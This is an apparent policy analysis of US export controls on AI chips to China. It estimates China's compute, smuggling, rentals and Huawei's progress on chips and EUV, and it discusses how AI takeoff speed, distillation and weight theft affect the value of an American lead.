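The agreement is weaker support than it appears, because Corvino thought the share of working chips could be anything from 10 to 30 per cent, which would put the total between 5.6 million and 1.9 million. Still, 2.8 million is the best-documented figure for that date. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) equates 660,000 H100-equivalents with roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a world total of about 22 million. The 2.8 million available to Chinese firms was therefore about an eighth of the world total.

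Estimates for late 2026 are higher. The Institute for Progress's estimate of 4.6 million includes Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rented compute. In ChinaTalk's newer model, rented compute is roughly 1.2 million, or a fifth of the total, which implies a total of nearly 6 million. Some of the increase since the spring is real growth and some comes from changes in method, but nobody outside the Chinese companies can say how much comes from each.

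Estimates of the ratio between the two countries' compute also differ. The Institute for Progress puts US training compute at about 16 times China's, while other estimates are five and ten times. In an earlier analysis, the institute estimated that if no American chips reached China, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026, depending on the numerical format used to rate Nvidia's newest chips. That analysis counts one year's production, so it does not show how large the gap in installed chips would be.

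The gap between individual chips can change faster than either ratio. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculated that the controls had created a 23.6-fold difference in performance between controlled and uncontrolled chips, which a recent relaxation of the rules reduced to 3.54-fold. Relaxing the rules does not by itself put better chips in Chinese data centres, though. Beijing has in effect blocked imports of the H200 chips that Washington agreed to sell.

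### How much gets through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 per cent interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. It used two methods. The first started with indictments and press investigations, which together alleged the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowered that number to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each seller handles, which gave about 700,000.

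Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. The trade is only a quarter larger than the known cases if journalists and prosecutors have found 80 per cent of it, but ten times as large if they have found 10 per cent. Epoch AI's central guess of 25 per cent draws partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble the rate for chip smuggling. ChinaTalk's earlier estimate of 452,000 falls well inside the interval.

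Epoch AI's total excludes rented computing power. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites the Institute for Progress's estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The estimate is based on 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents (22 per cent) in 2026 and 2.8 million of 8.8 million (32 per cent) in 2027. In April, ChinaTalk put the share above a third, but it now puts it at about a fifth, or a third of the compute suitable for training leading models. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites the Institute's estimate that smuggled chips provide another fifth of China's AI compute.

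More than 40 per cent of China's AI compute in late 2026 may have come from smuggling or from rentals that BIS had not tried to stop. That is a serious failure if the controls were meant to keep American chips out of Chinese hands, but less serious if they were meant to make compute scarcer and more expensive, since smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The November rule could have such a quick effect because China rents so much of its compute.

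### What Chinese developers report

Chinese companies report a shortage of computing power. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has said that its shortage could worsen over the next two years. Hindustan Times notes that both companies, like ByteDance, are believed to hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. Smaller developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai lack that protection and need new models to keep raising money.

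The shortage existed before November. In August 2025 DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, which officials had encouraged it to use, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) says such companies can either use their limited compute to improve the next model or use some of it to learn to work without American chips.

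These reports deserve some caution because the accounts of Moonshot's and Z.ai's plans come from unnamed people, and a chip shortage is a convenient explanation for a late or disappointing model. The companies are also held back because OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. The Business Times reports that this had already delayed Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November, before the rental rule threatened to push it into 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that the limits on distillation will hurt sooner, because they affect the refinement of existing models, while the loss of rented chips will mainly hurt the large training runs behind new flagship models.

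### Good Chinese models and the missing comparison

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. This gap alone doesn't show whether the controls have worked, though critics often take it as proof that they have failed and defenders as proof that they have kept China behind. The effect of the controls is the difference between Chinese AI today and the AI that China would have if its companies had been free to buy chips. The controls account for the whole delay if those companies would otherwise have drawn level with the Americans, but for almost none of it if they would have been six months behind anyway.

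A good Chinese model may even owe its quality to chips that the controls were supposed to keep from China. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that four Chinese laboratories had trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the laboratories can only rent or smuggle. If he is right, those models are evidence that the laboratories are getting around the controls, not that compute is unimportant.

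Chinese companies responded to the chip shortage by getting more out of each chip, according to an article in The Cipher Brief, so the controls may have partly offset their own effect. In written testimony to a House committee, Chan called efficiency a much more central part of research at Chinese laboratories than at American ones, "largely out of necessity". If China could have bought chips freely, its methods might have been somewhat more wasteful, but the waste probably wouldn't have cancelled out the extra chips. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group, points out in the same article that the most advanced work needs both efficiency and raw compute.

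*United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026) reports an Institute for Progress finding that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would normally produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation recovers about half of that. The comparison is with a China that could not distil, rather than one that could buy chips freely. Some of the 16-fold gap would exist without controls because American companies spend far more. The paper also cites Goldman Sachs projections that the largest American technology companies would spend $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, about 7.5 times the $102 billion projected for China's. If Chinese companies had spent that $102 billion on the same chips at the same prices as American companies, the gap might have been nearer 7- or 8-fold than 16-fold. They would probably have spent more without controls, so the controls may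 be responsible for more of the gap than this calculation suggests.

The November rule may provide better evidence because it will affect some laboratories more than others. If developers that depend on rented chips fall behind those with stockpiles during 2027, lost compute will be a likely cause. A wider gap between China and the United States would be harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* predicts a gap of up to nine months, but cites both the chip rules and the crackdown on distillation as causes. It also notes that Artificial Analysis, whose index it uses to compare the models, recently changed its methods, which slightly lowered Chinese models' scores.

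## How China's own chipmaking erodes the effect

E, the date when China's own chips close the compute gap, depends on how quickly Chinese companies can replace foreign chips and chipmaking tools with their own (indigenisation). The controls may bring that date forward, because a country that cannot buy chips has more reason to learn to make them. If this effect is large, controls could leave the United States worse off when AI arrives late, whereas a small effect would only make them less useful over time.

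### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

Huawei designs the Ascend processors, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips, and SMIC manufactures them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of its newest model, the Ascend 950PR, in 2026. The company expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion.

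This is very little compared with American output. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, estimates that the 750,000 chips provide less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity that Huawei's American competitors produce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The two estimates are compatible because both are upper bounds and Bresnick compares only one Huawei model with the output of several American companies.

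Each Ascend chip is also weaker. David Feith, in a text published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and thinks the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, Huawei has moved its next chip from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year and plans further generations for 2028 and 2029. Each of the three should have roughly double the computing power of the one before. That is an eightfold increase in total, so if Huawei keeps to its schedule, its best chip of 2029 will be about as powerful as Nvidia's best chip of 2026.

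Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them, and says its technology will soon connect 100,000 in one cluster. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in the same region, has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

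### The bottlenecks

A chip factory uses light to print circuits on discs of silicon called wafers. SMIC does this with immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines that it bought from ASML. They shine light of a longer wavelength than EUV through a thin layer of water. China therefore needs a domestic substitute for the DUV machines, in case foreign suppliers stop selling and servicing them, and a domestic EUV machine, which it has never been able to buy abroad.

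A Chinese substitute for DUV machines is much nearer. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that China had begun producing immersion DUV machines. The producer plans to deliver five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027 to SMIC and other Chinese manufacturers, according to *중국 다음 굴기는 EUV...'中 맨해튼 프로젝트' 재조명* (최). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares those five with ASML's 130 a year, though Chinese toolmakers have done much better in etching and deposition, the steps that remove and add material. JPMorgan's analysts caution that building a few machines is very different from building ones that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers.

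Progress on EUV is harder to judge. In *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, Jacobs relays a Reuters investigation of a prototype that engineers in Shenzhen, including former ASML staff, completed in early 2025. It generates EUV light but had not produced a working chip when Reuters published its account that December. The team built it partly from second-hand components of ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, which is reasonable for one prototype but would be a poor way to equip factories. The mirrors are especially difficult. ASML gets them from the German company Carl Zeiss, which needs months to make and align them.

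In October 2026 a start-up called Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it claims produces 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* describes it as still years from being useful. ASML introduced 250-watt sources for commercial production in 2018 and 2019. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* notes that Langdao's output is, on paper, similar to that of the earliest Western and Japanese sources, from the late 2000s and early 2010s. Their makers took about six to ten years to reach 250 watts. At the same pace, China would have a production-grade light source between about 2032 and 2036. China could go faster because EUV machines are now known to work, but the light source is only one part of the machine.

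Printing advanced chips on DUV machines lowers SMIC's yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Its yield is well below TSMC's for comparable chips. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* cites a JPMorgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished product, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC.

SMIC is nevertheless expanding. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that its capacity for 7-nanometre and more advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Tom's Hardware describes a plan for a fivefold increase to 100,000 over two years, then half a million by 2030. That implies a starting capacity of only 20,000, so analysts disagree by a factor of two about SMIC's capacity, even before accounting for yield. If SemiAnalysis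 is right that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend processor dies (the bare chips cut from a wafer), SMIC's capacity isn't currently limiting Huawei.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory currently limits China's AI chip production, according to Epoch AI. Huawei has relied on stockpiles of foreign memory, smuggled memory and slower substitutes. If it could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading maker of this memory, cannot buy EUV machines either. So the December 2024 control on memory may be doing more than the EUV ban to hold back Chinese AI chips in 2026, though it attracted much less attention. Its effect could end sooner than the ban's, since Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to grow and the shortage to ease by 2030.

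The finished processor and its memory must be packaged together with very short, dense connections between them. Martijn Rasser told The Cipher Brief that China might become self-sufficient in older components and packaging by 2028. His forecast doesn't establish when China will have enough of the advanced packaging that AI chips need.

Software is the remaining difficulty. Most developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and must adapt their work to CANN, Huawei's equivalent, to use its chips. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers. This was a marked improvement on the previous year, when DeepSeek failed to train a model on them. But running a finished model is easier than training one, and leading Chinese laboratories still train mostly on Nvidia's chips. Huawei counts 5,270 developers active on its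 AI chips each month, according to The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*.

### When China could catch up

Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards 70 per cent self-sufficiency in the whole chip supply chain by 2028. Rasser thinks this might be possible for older technology but finds the date "not credible for leading-edge semiconductors". Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade.

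| Who gives the date | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ren Zhengfei | 70 per cent self-sufficiency in the chip supply chain | 2028 |
| Chinese government | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the EUV project | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 |
| Epoch AI | Shortage of Chinese memory eases | By 2030 |
| Experts cited by Jo | A viable Chinese EUV machine | Probably after 2036 |

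The early dates come mostly from people with an incentive to give them. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University told Jo that state-backed projects need to show results and that prototypes attract funding. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, thinks Beijing may also want to persuade Washington that the controls are pointless. He recalls that an earlier Chinese lithography machine caused excitement, but he has not heard of any factory using it in mass production. Outsiders can also be too dismissive, however. In 2025, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to reach the stage that the Shenzhen engineers reached that year.

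None of these milestones would close the compute gap by itself. Suppose Huawei's output in 2026 is 4 per cent of Nvidia's, a 25-fold gap. If that percentage doubled every year, Huawei would match Nvidia around 2031. If it grew by half each year, Huawei would catch up around 2034. Starting from 1 per cent, the same growth rates give about 2033 and the late 2030s. Even the slower rate would be an achievement, because Nvidia's output is growing too. If Nvidia doubled its output every year, Huawei would have to triple its own to sustain that rate.

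The Council on Foreign Relations is more pessimistic still about Huawei, and claims that even if the company increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half as much as Nvidia. For that to be true, Huawei would have to start from less than 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's 2027 output, which is hard to reconcile with a present share close to Epoch AI's ceiling. Still, nothing in the 2026 figures suggests parity before 2030. The gap could matter less before then, because other Chinese companies also design AI chips and China does not need to match Nvidia's worldwide sales to supply its own best laboratories.

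### Whether the controls sped China up

Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, argues in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) that the controls on equipment slowed China down a great deal. He thinks that if SMIC had received its first EUV machine in 2019, it would have bought many more, with more help from the Chinese government, and become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. He also thinks Western companies would have invested less because they expected Chinese competition to reduce their profits. Instead, Huawei's largest supplier was a shell company that illegally obtained more than two million chips from TSMC.

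Only the blocked first purchase is documented, and the rest of this alternative history is Miller's judgement. With a full set of ASML's machines, SMIC would have made far more chips in China, but China would have remained just as dependent on foreign tools. Controls can therefore speed up Chinese toolmaking while slowing Chinese chip production, which people who argue that controls speed China up often overlook. The compute gap depends on the number and quality of chips, so faster toolmaking narrows it only once the new tools make more chips than the banned ones would have made.

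Bresnick, writing for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that Beijing would have pursued self-sufficiency in any case. Chinese leaders identified advanced chips as a strategic weakness more than ten years ago, and have since tried to keep buying foreign chips while learning to make their own. Beijing has told data-centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half their tools from Chinese toolmakers. It has also considered letting laboratories use Nvidia's H200 chips for advanced research. Bresnick concludes that strict controls would now add little to China's drive for self-sufficiency, because Beijing knows that Washington could cut off its supply at any time, even after a temporary relaxation.

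The timing of China's subsidies supports the claim that Beijing had already decided to build its own chip industry. The Cipher Brief cites a Semiconductor Industry Association figure of well over $150 billion in Chinese state support between 2014 and 2030. The subsidies began four years before the United States started pressing the Dutch over EUV exports.

The effort started early, but its pace may have changed since. The Cipher Brief also reports that Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53 per cent in early 2025 while total investment in chips fell slightly, and takes this as a sign that the controls have "supercharged" the effort. Some of that money may have gone on stockpiling foreign machines before the next round of controls, which would expand China's factories without making them less dependent on foreign suppliers.

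Controls also give Chinese suppliers customers. Without Nvidia's best chips, Alibaba and Tencent have more reason to buy Huawei's Ascend chips, and their orders pay for Huawei's next design. Nvidia's chief executive says the company's share of the Chinese market for AI chips has fallen to zero. The controls are only partly responsible for that, because Beijing's purchasing directives and its resistance to H200 imports also contributed.

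The best evidence of a speed-up comes from lithography. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, founded in 2002, had almost no market share after two decades of trying to replace foreign machines. In August 2023, ten months after the October 2022 controls, a new state-owned company started with 7 billion yuan in capital. It absorbed Shanghai Micro's lithography team and another from an affiliate of a Huawei-linked toolmaker, and is now building the immersion machines. The EUV project has a similar history. China began offering foreign chip specialists signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan in 2019, the year the Dutch government blocked delivery of SMIC's machine. One recruit, a former head of light-source technology at ASML, led a team that filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months.

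The timing suggests that the controls prompted China's bigger effort, but China may have been ready for one by then anyway. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) finds that US controls correlate with faster Chinese chip production, but the same correlation would appear if Washington tightened controls because Chinese chipmakers were improving. ASML's finance chief has warned that the MATCH Act, a proposed American law, would push China to build its own chipmaking tools. He may be right, but ASML sells machines to China and so has a financial interest in the matter.

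In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) say earlier research shows that restrictions appear to have encouraged China to replace foreign technology. Their own study covers software, and counts how often developers "forked" (copied in order to modify) the code of open language-model projects around major American policy events. Weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. Chinese developers seem to have responded to the controls, but a programmer can copy a project in minutes, so their response reveals little about how much faster a country can learn to make mirrors for EUV machines.

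### The Soviet precedent

Between 1949 and 1994 the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, including computers and chipmaking equipment, through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The Soviet Union responded largely by copying. *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers* (1978), by N. C. Davis and Seymour Goodman, describes a family of machines that Moscow and its allies modelled on IBM's System/360. Miller's *Chip War* (2022) argues that copying was bound to keep the Soviet industry behind. It cites a 1985 CIA study which found that Soviet copies of American microprocessors came about five years after the originals.

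The Soviet case is good evidence that a determined government can spend decades under export controls without catching up. It is much weaker evidence of how much controls speed up domestic chipmaking. The Soviet Union wanted to be self-sufficient before the controls, and nobody can observe how its industry would have developed with free access to Western chips. Its factories also had few civilian customers to pay for new designs, whereas Huawei sells to some of the world's largest internet companies. Soviet engineers also copied chips that American companies soon replaced. EUV machines have been in commercial use since the late 2010s and still make the most advanced chips, so a Chinese copy that arrives ten years late could still be useful.

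### An illustrative crossing time

A simple example, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on the speed-up. Suppose that with controls the United States starts with 10 times as much compute as China, and that the ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.2 a year as Chinese factories expand. Without controls, China buys American chips. The ratio starts at 4 and stays there, because Chinese chipmakers have less reason to expand. The two paths cross when 10 / 1.2ᵗ = 4, so

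t = ln(2.5) / ln(1.2) ≈ 5 years.

Without controls, the United States has a ratio of 4 whether transformative AI arrives in year three or year ten. With controls, the ratio is 5.8 in year three but 1.6 in year ten. ICLE and other critics fear the year-ten outcome.

If the controls do not speed up Chinese production, and the ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.2 a year with or without them, their benefit fades but never becomes negative. The ratio starts at 10 with the controls and 4 without them, so it is always two and a half times as high with them. The difference falls from 6 at the start to 2.4 after five years and about 1 after ten.

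Between these extremes, the crossing time depends on how fast the ratio would have shrunk without controls:

| Yearly shrinkage without controls | Yearly shrinkage with controls | Years until controls start to hurt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 5 |
| 1.05 | 1.2 | 7 |
| 1.10 | 1.2 | 10.5 |
| 1.15 | 1.2 | 21.5 |
| 1.20 | 1.2 | Never |

In every row, China catches up at the same pace under controls. To show that controls backfire on long timelines, a critic therefore has to show that Chinese chipmaking is growing much faster than it would have without them, not just that it is growing quickly. If controls sped it up only slightly, the crossing time would be so far away that few forecasts reach it. But even a benefit that never turns negative can become too small to justify the sales that American firms lose.

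The example compares two countries' futures from the day a control begins, which was the choice in 2022. By late 2026, much of the speed-up in China's chipmaking, whatever its size, has already happened. If Washington lifted the controls tomorrow, Beijing would not close its EUV laboratory or send the former ASML engineers home, and it would have good reason to expect the controls to return. An official now needs to know how much further another year of controls would speed China up. On that question, Bresnick's argument is strong for chip controls but weaker for new limits on equipment that Chinese factories can still buy, because those limits would give Chinese toolmakers customers they do not yet have.

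### How to measure the speed-up

Researchers could compare tools that foreign companies are still allowed to sell to China with similar tools that are restricted. If Chinese suppliers gained market share faster in the restricted categories after 2022, but not before, the difference would be a first estimate of how much the controls sped up their growth. The estimate would probably be too low, since restrictions on one tool give factories a reason to distrust foreign suppliers of all the others. Beijing's rule that factories should buy half their tools at home adds to the problem by raising the Chinese share in every category. Comparing factories under strict controls with those under lighter ones would have the same problem, but each factory's purchase records from before and after 2022 would at least show when the change began.

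Any study of how China's own chipmaking erodes the effect of export controls has to count chips by where they were made. Huawei's sales for 2024 and 2025 include processors that TSMC manufactured in Taiwan, so the sales figures overstate how quickly Chinese factories were improving. Engineers can usually tell who manufactured a chip by taking it apart. The number of working chips made each month from Chinese wafers and with Chinese memory would be a much better measure than revenue or announced capacity.

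The decision to sell H200s could have been a direct test if Beijing had let Chinese companies buy them in large numbers. Researchers could then have seen whether orders for Ascends fell and whether Huawei and SMIC cut their investment plans.

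## How takeoff speed changes the value of a lead

Suppose that when transformative AI arrives, Chinese chipmakers have not caught up and American models are eight months ahead. Whether the year is 2028 or 2045, that lead could be decisive or worth very little, depending on how much AI improves in eight months.

Let L be the lead in months and d the number of months in which AI capability doubles. The leader's AI is then more capable than its rival's by a factor of

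2^(L/d).

An eight-month lead makes the leader about 1.6 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every twelve months, and 4 times as capable if it doubles every four months.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 months | 1.6 | 4 | 16 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 64 |

The formula needs a measure of capability that can double, such as the length of task a model can finish. Different measures double at different rates, so the same lead can be a fourfold advantage on one measure and a twofold advantage on another.

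### When AI speeds up AI research

In a fast takeoff, the doubling time d falls because AI does more of the research that improves AI. Suppose d drops from twelve months to four once AI reaches a certain level, and the leader reaches that level eight months before its rival. During those eight months, the leader's capability doubles twice while the rival still improves at the old pace. When the rival reaches that level, the leader is ahead by a factor of 4, up from 1.6 before the speedup, although its lead is still eight months.

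The rival could prevent this by getting the same help at the same time, for example by stealing the leader's best research model. Both countries would then speed up together, the factor would stay at 1.6, and the lead would shrink to less than three months.

How far AI has already shortened d is uncertain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong the effect must be for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. Better AI adds to research effort, research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make better AI. The acceleration sustains itself if a gain that goes round this loop comes back larger than it started. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and their rough estimates give the condition

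1 × 6.5 × r > 1, or r > 0.15.

The return on research is 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. The index rises by 6.5 points when efficiency grows 2.7-fold. The unknown r is the proportional gain in research effort from AI that scores one point higher. Each extra point therefore has to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9 per cent, so they conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. They take a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive, and spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The engineers' estimate is probably too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point. But the threshold is uncertain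 too. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs still only triple, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and 9 per cent would be enough to sustain the loop.

The companies' own measurements suggest that r is rising. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for its 2025 models. OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months, though this shows how much OpenAI uses AI in research, not how much it gains from doing so. METR's November finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is better evidence, because it comes from outside the company. Doubling the pace halves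 d, even if the loop is not self-sustaining. If d falls from twelve months to six, the factor for an eight-month lead rises from 1.6 to 2.5.

There are also good reasons to expect the acceleration to stall. Researchers have to test ideas on chips, so adding AI researchers may only lengthen the wait for experiments. AI also helps most where a program can check the answer quickly, and some of those gains have a ceiling. If code uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency, research can at most double that. AI might therefore cause a spurt, in which d falls for a year and then rises while the rival catches up. Or it might get much better at coding and mathematics without improving as quickly at the less well-defined work that matters to an economy or an army. In METR's 2025 pilot survey, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic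 efficiency) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent.

The need for chips slows a takeoff but makes export controls matter more to it. There is some evidence that new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they advance beyond what the available training compute can use, and capability is then proportional to the square of that compute. In that case, a country with a tenth of the leader's compute would stall at a hundredth of the leader's capability, even if it had stolen every algorithm.

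### What shortens a lead

It is easier for a developer to catch up with the frontier than to advance it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite an argument that this is because computing power and data bring diminishing returns. A follower can also take some of the leader's work.

Distillation is the cheapest way to copy a leader's capabilities. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. Distillation works only on models that the leader lets outsiders use. If a company kept its best research model to itself during a takeoff, rivals could distil only the weaker models it sold.

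A model can be stolen regardless of what the company sells. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are stored in files, and a thief who copies them gets the finished model without paying to train it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place the AI companies at level two or three on a widely used five-level security scale, where level five can withstand the most capable states. They think reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months.

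Stealing the leader's model lets the thief catch up briefly. If the leader's capability then doubles every four months and the thief cannot improve the model, the leader will again be four times as capable after eight months. With enough chips and engineers, the thief could use the model to speed up its own research and stay much closer. Chip controls and laboratory security therefore make each other more effective, and both are more valuable when takeoff is fast.

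Companies also give models away by publishing the weights, though the leader usually holds back its best model. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it released GPT-5 in August 2025. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141 and GPT-5 scores 150. Finally, a rival may discover the leader's method independently, and chip controls can only slow its experiments.

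### How far behind Chinese and open models are

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) found it about eight months behind the American frontier. The model looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report.

CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and developers could not have trained on two of them. It gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's model did nearly as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mathematics, scoring 96 per cent on one test where GPT-5.5 scored 99, but it solved 32 per cent of the cybersecurity tasks while GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent.

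Epoch AI measures a related gap, between the best models with published weights and the best closed ones. The two gaps overlap because most leading open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

CAISI's estimate of eight months and Epoch AI's estimate of four may be compatible. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. It also warns that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often reach Chinese models through outside companies that may run them badly. That problem does not explain CAISI's result, since CAISI ran DeepSeek's model itself and reproduced one of the company's published scores.

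The lag seems to be larger in cyberattack ability, which matters more to a military than what most benchmarks measure. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in a British and American evaluation, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October.

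Other measurements suggest that China has nearly caught up. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that in an October comparison by Bloomberg Intelligence, DeepSeek scored 81.1 on a benchmark and Anthropic scored 83.4. The gap had been 9 per cent in May. But converting a gap in scores into months requires knowing how fast scores rise, and the gap tends to shrink on any test that the best models have nearly mastered.

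Short trends are a poor guide to how the gap will change. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, an article in Tom's Hardware, reports a September estimate by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, which campaigns for open models. Mozilla put the gap at 4.4 months and calculated that capability doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Yet Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth place in Artificial Analysis's ranking between July and September. In Mozilla's data, which ended on 1 September, the best open model was three points behind the leader. By late November, Tom's Hardware reported, the best American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese one 47. Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, which explains part of the wider gap.

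Most of this evidence fits a lead of four to eight months. If capability doubles every twelve months, that lead makes the leader 1.3 to 1.6 times as capable, so it hardly matters which end of the range is right. If capability doubles every two months, the same lead makes the leader 4 to 16 times as capable. The comparisons behind this estimate cover only released models, so if a takeoff began inside an American company, the gap would grow there before public tests could show it.

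### Four combinations of timeline and takeoff

The case for controls is strongest when timelines are short and takeoff is fast, because a lead of months then becomes a large difference in capability. But most of the chips that matter are already in place in that scenario, so the useful measures are those that work within a year: limits on rented compute, action against smuggling, and security against theft.

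If AI arrives soon but takes off slowly, China reaches each level of capability a few months after the United States, which makes little difference at that pace. Controls can still limit how many copies of its models China can run. The advantage of running more copies accumulates year by year, so the compute gap has to last through a takeoff of perhaps fifteen years. If AGI arrives in 2028, controls would have to work into the 2040s. People who expect AGI that soon often assume that controls need to work only until it arrives. Under a slow takeoff, the growth of China's own chip industry matters almost as much as it would if timelines were long.

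Today's controls are least useful if timelines are long and takeoff is slow. Their effect on China's computing power will probably have faded by the time AI is transformative, and a lead of a few months would matter little even then. The controls would have to be justified by their effect on ordinary military and commercial uses of chips in the meantime.

A fast takeoff after a long wait is harder to plan for, and many AI researchers consider it plausible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who estimated an even chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half of them saw at least an even chance that technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast within five years of AI reaching that level.

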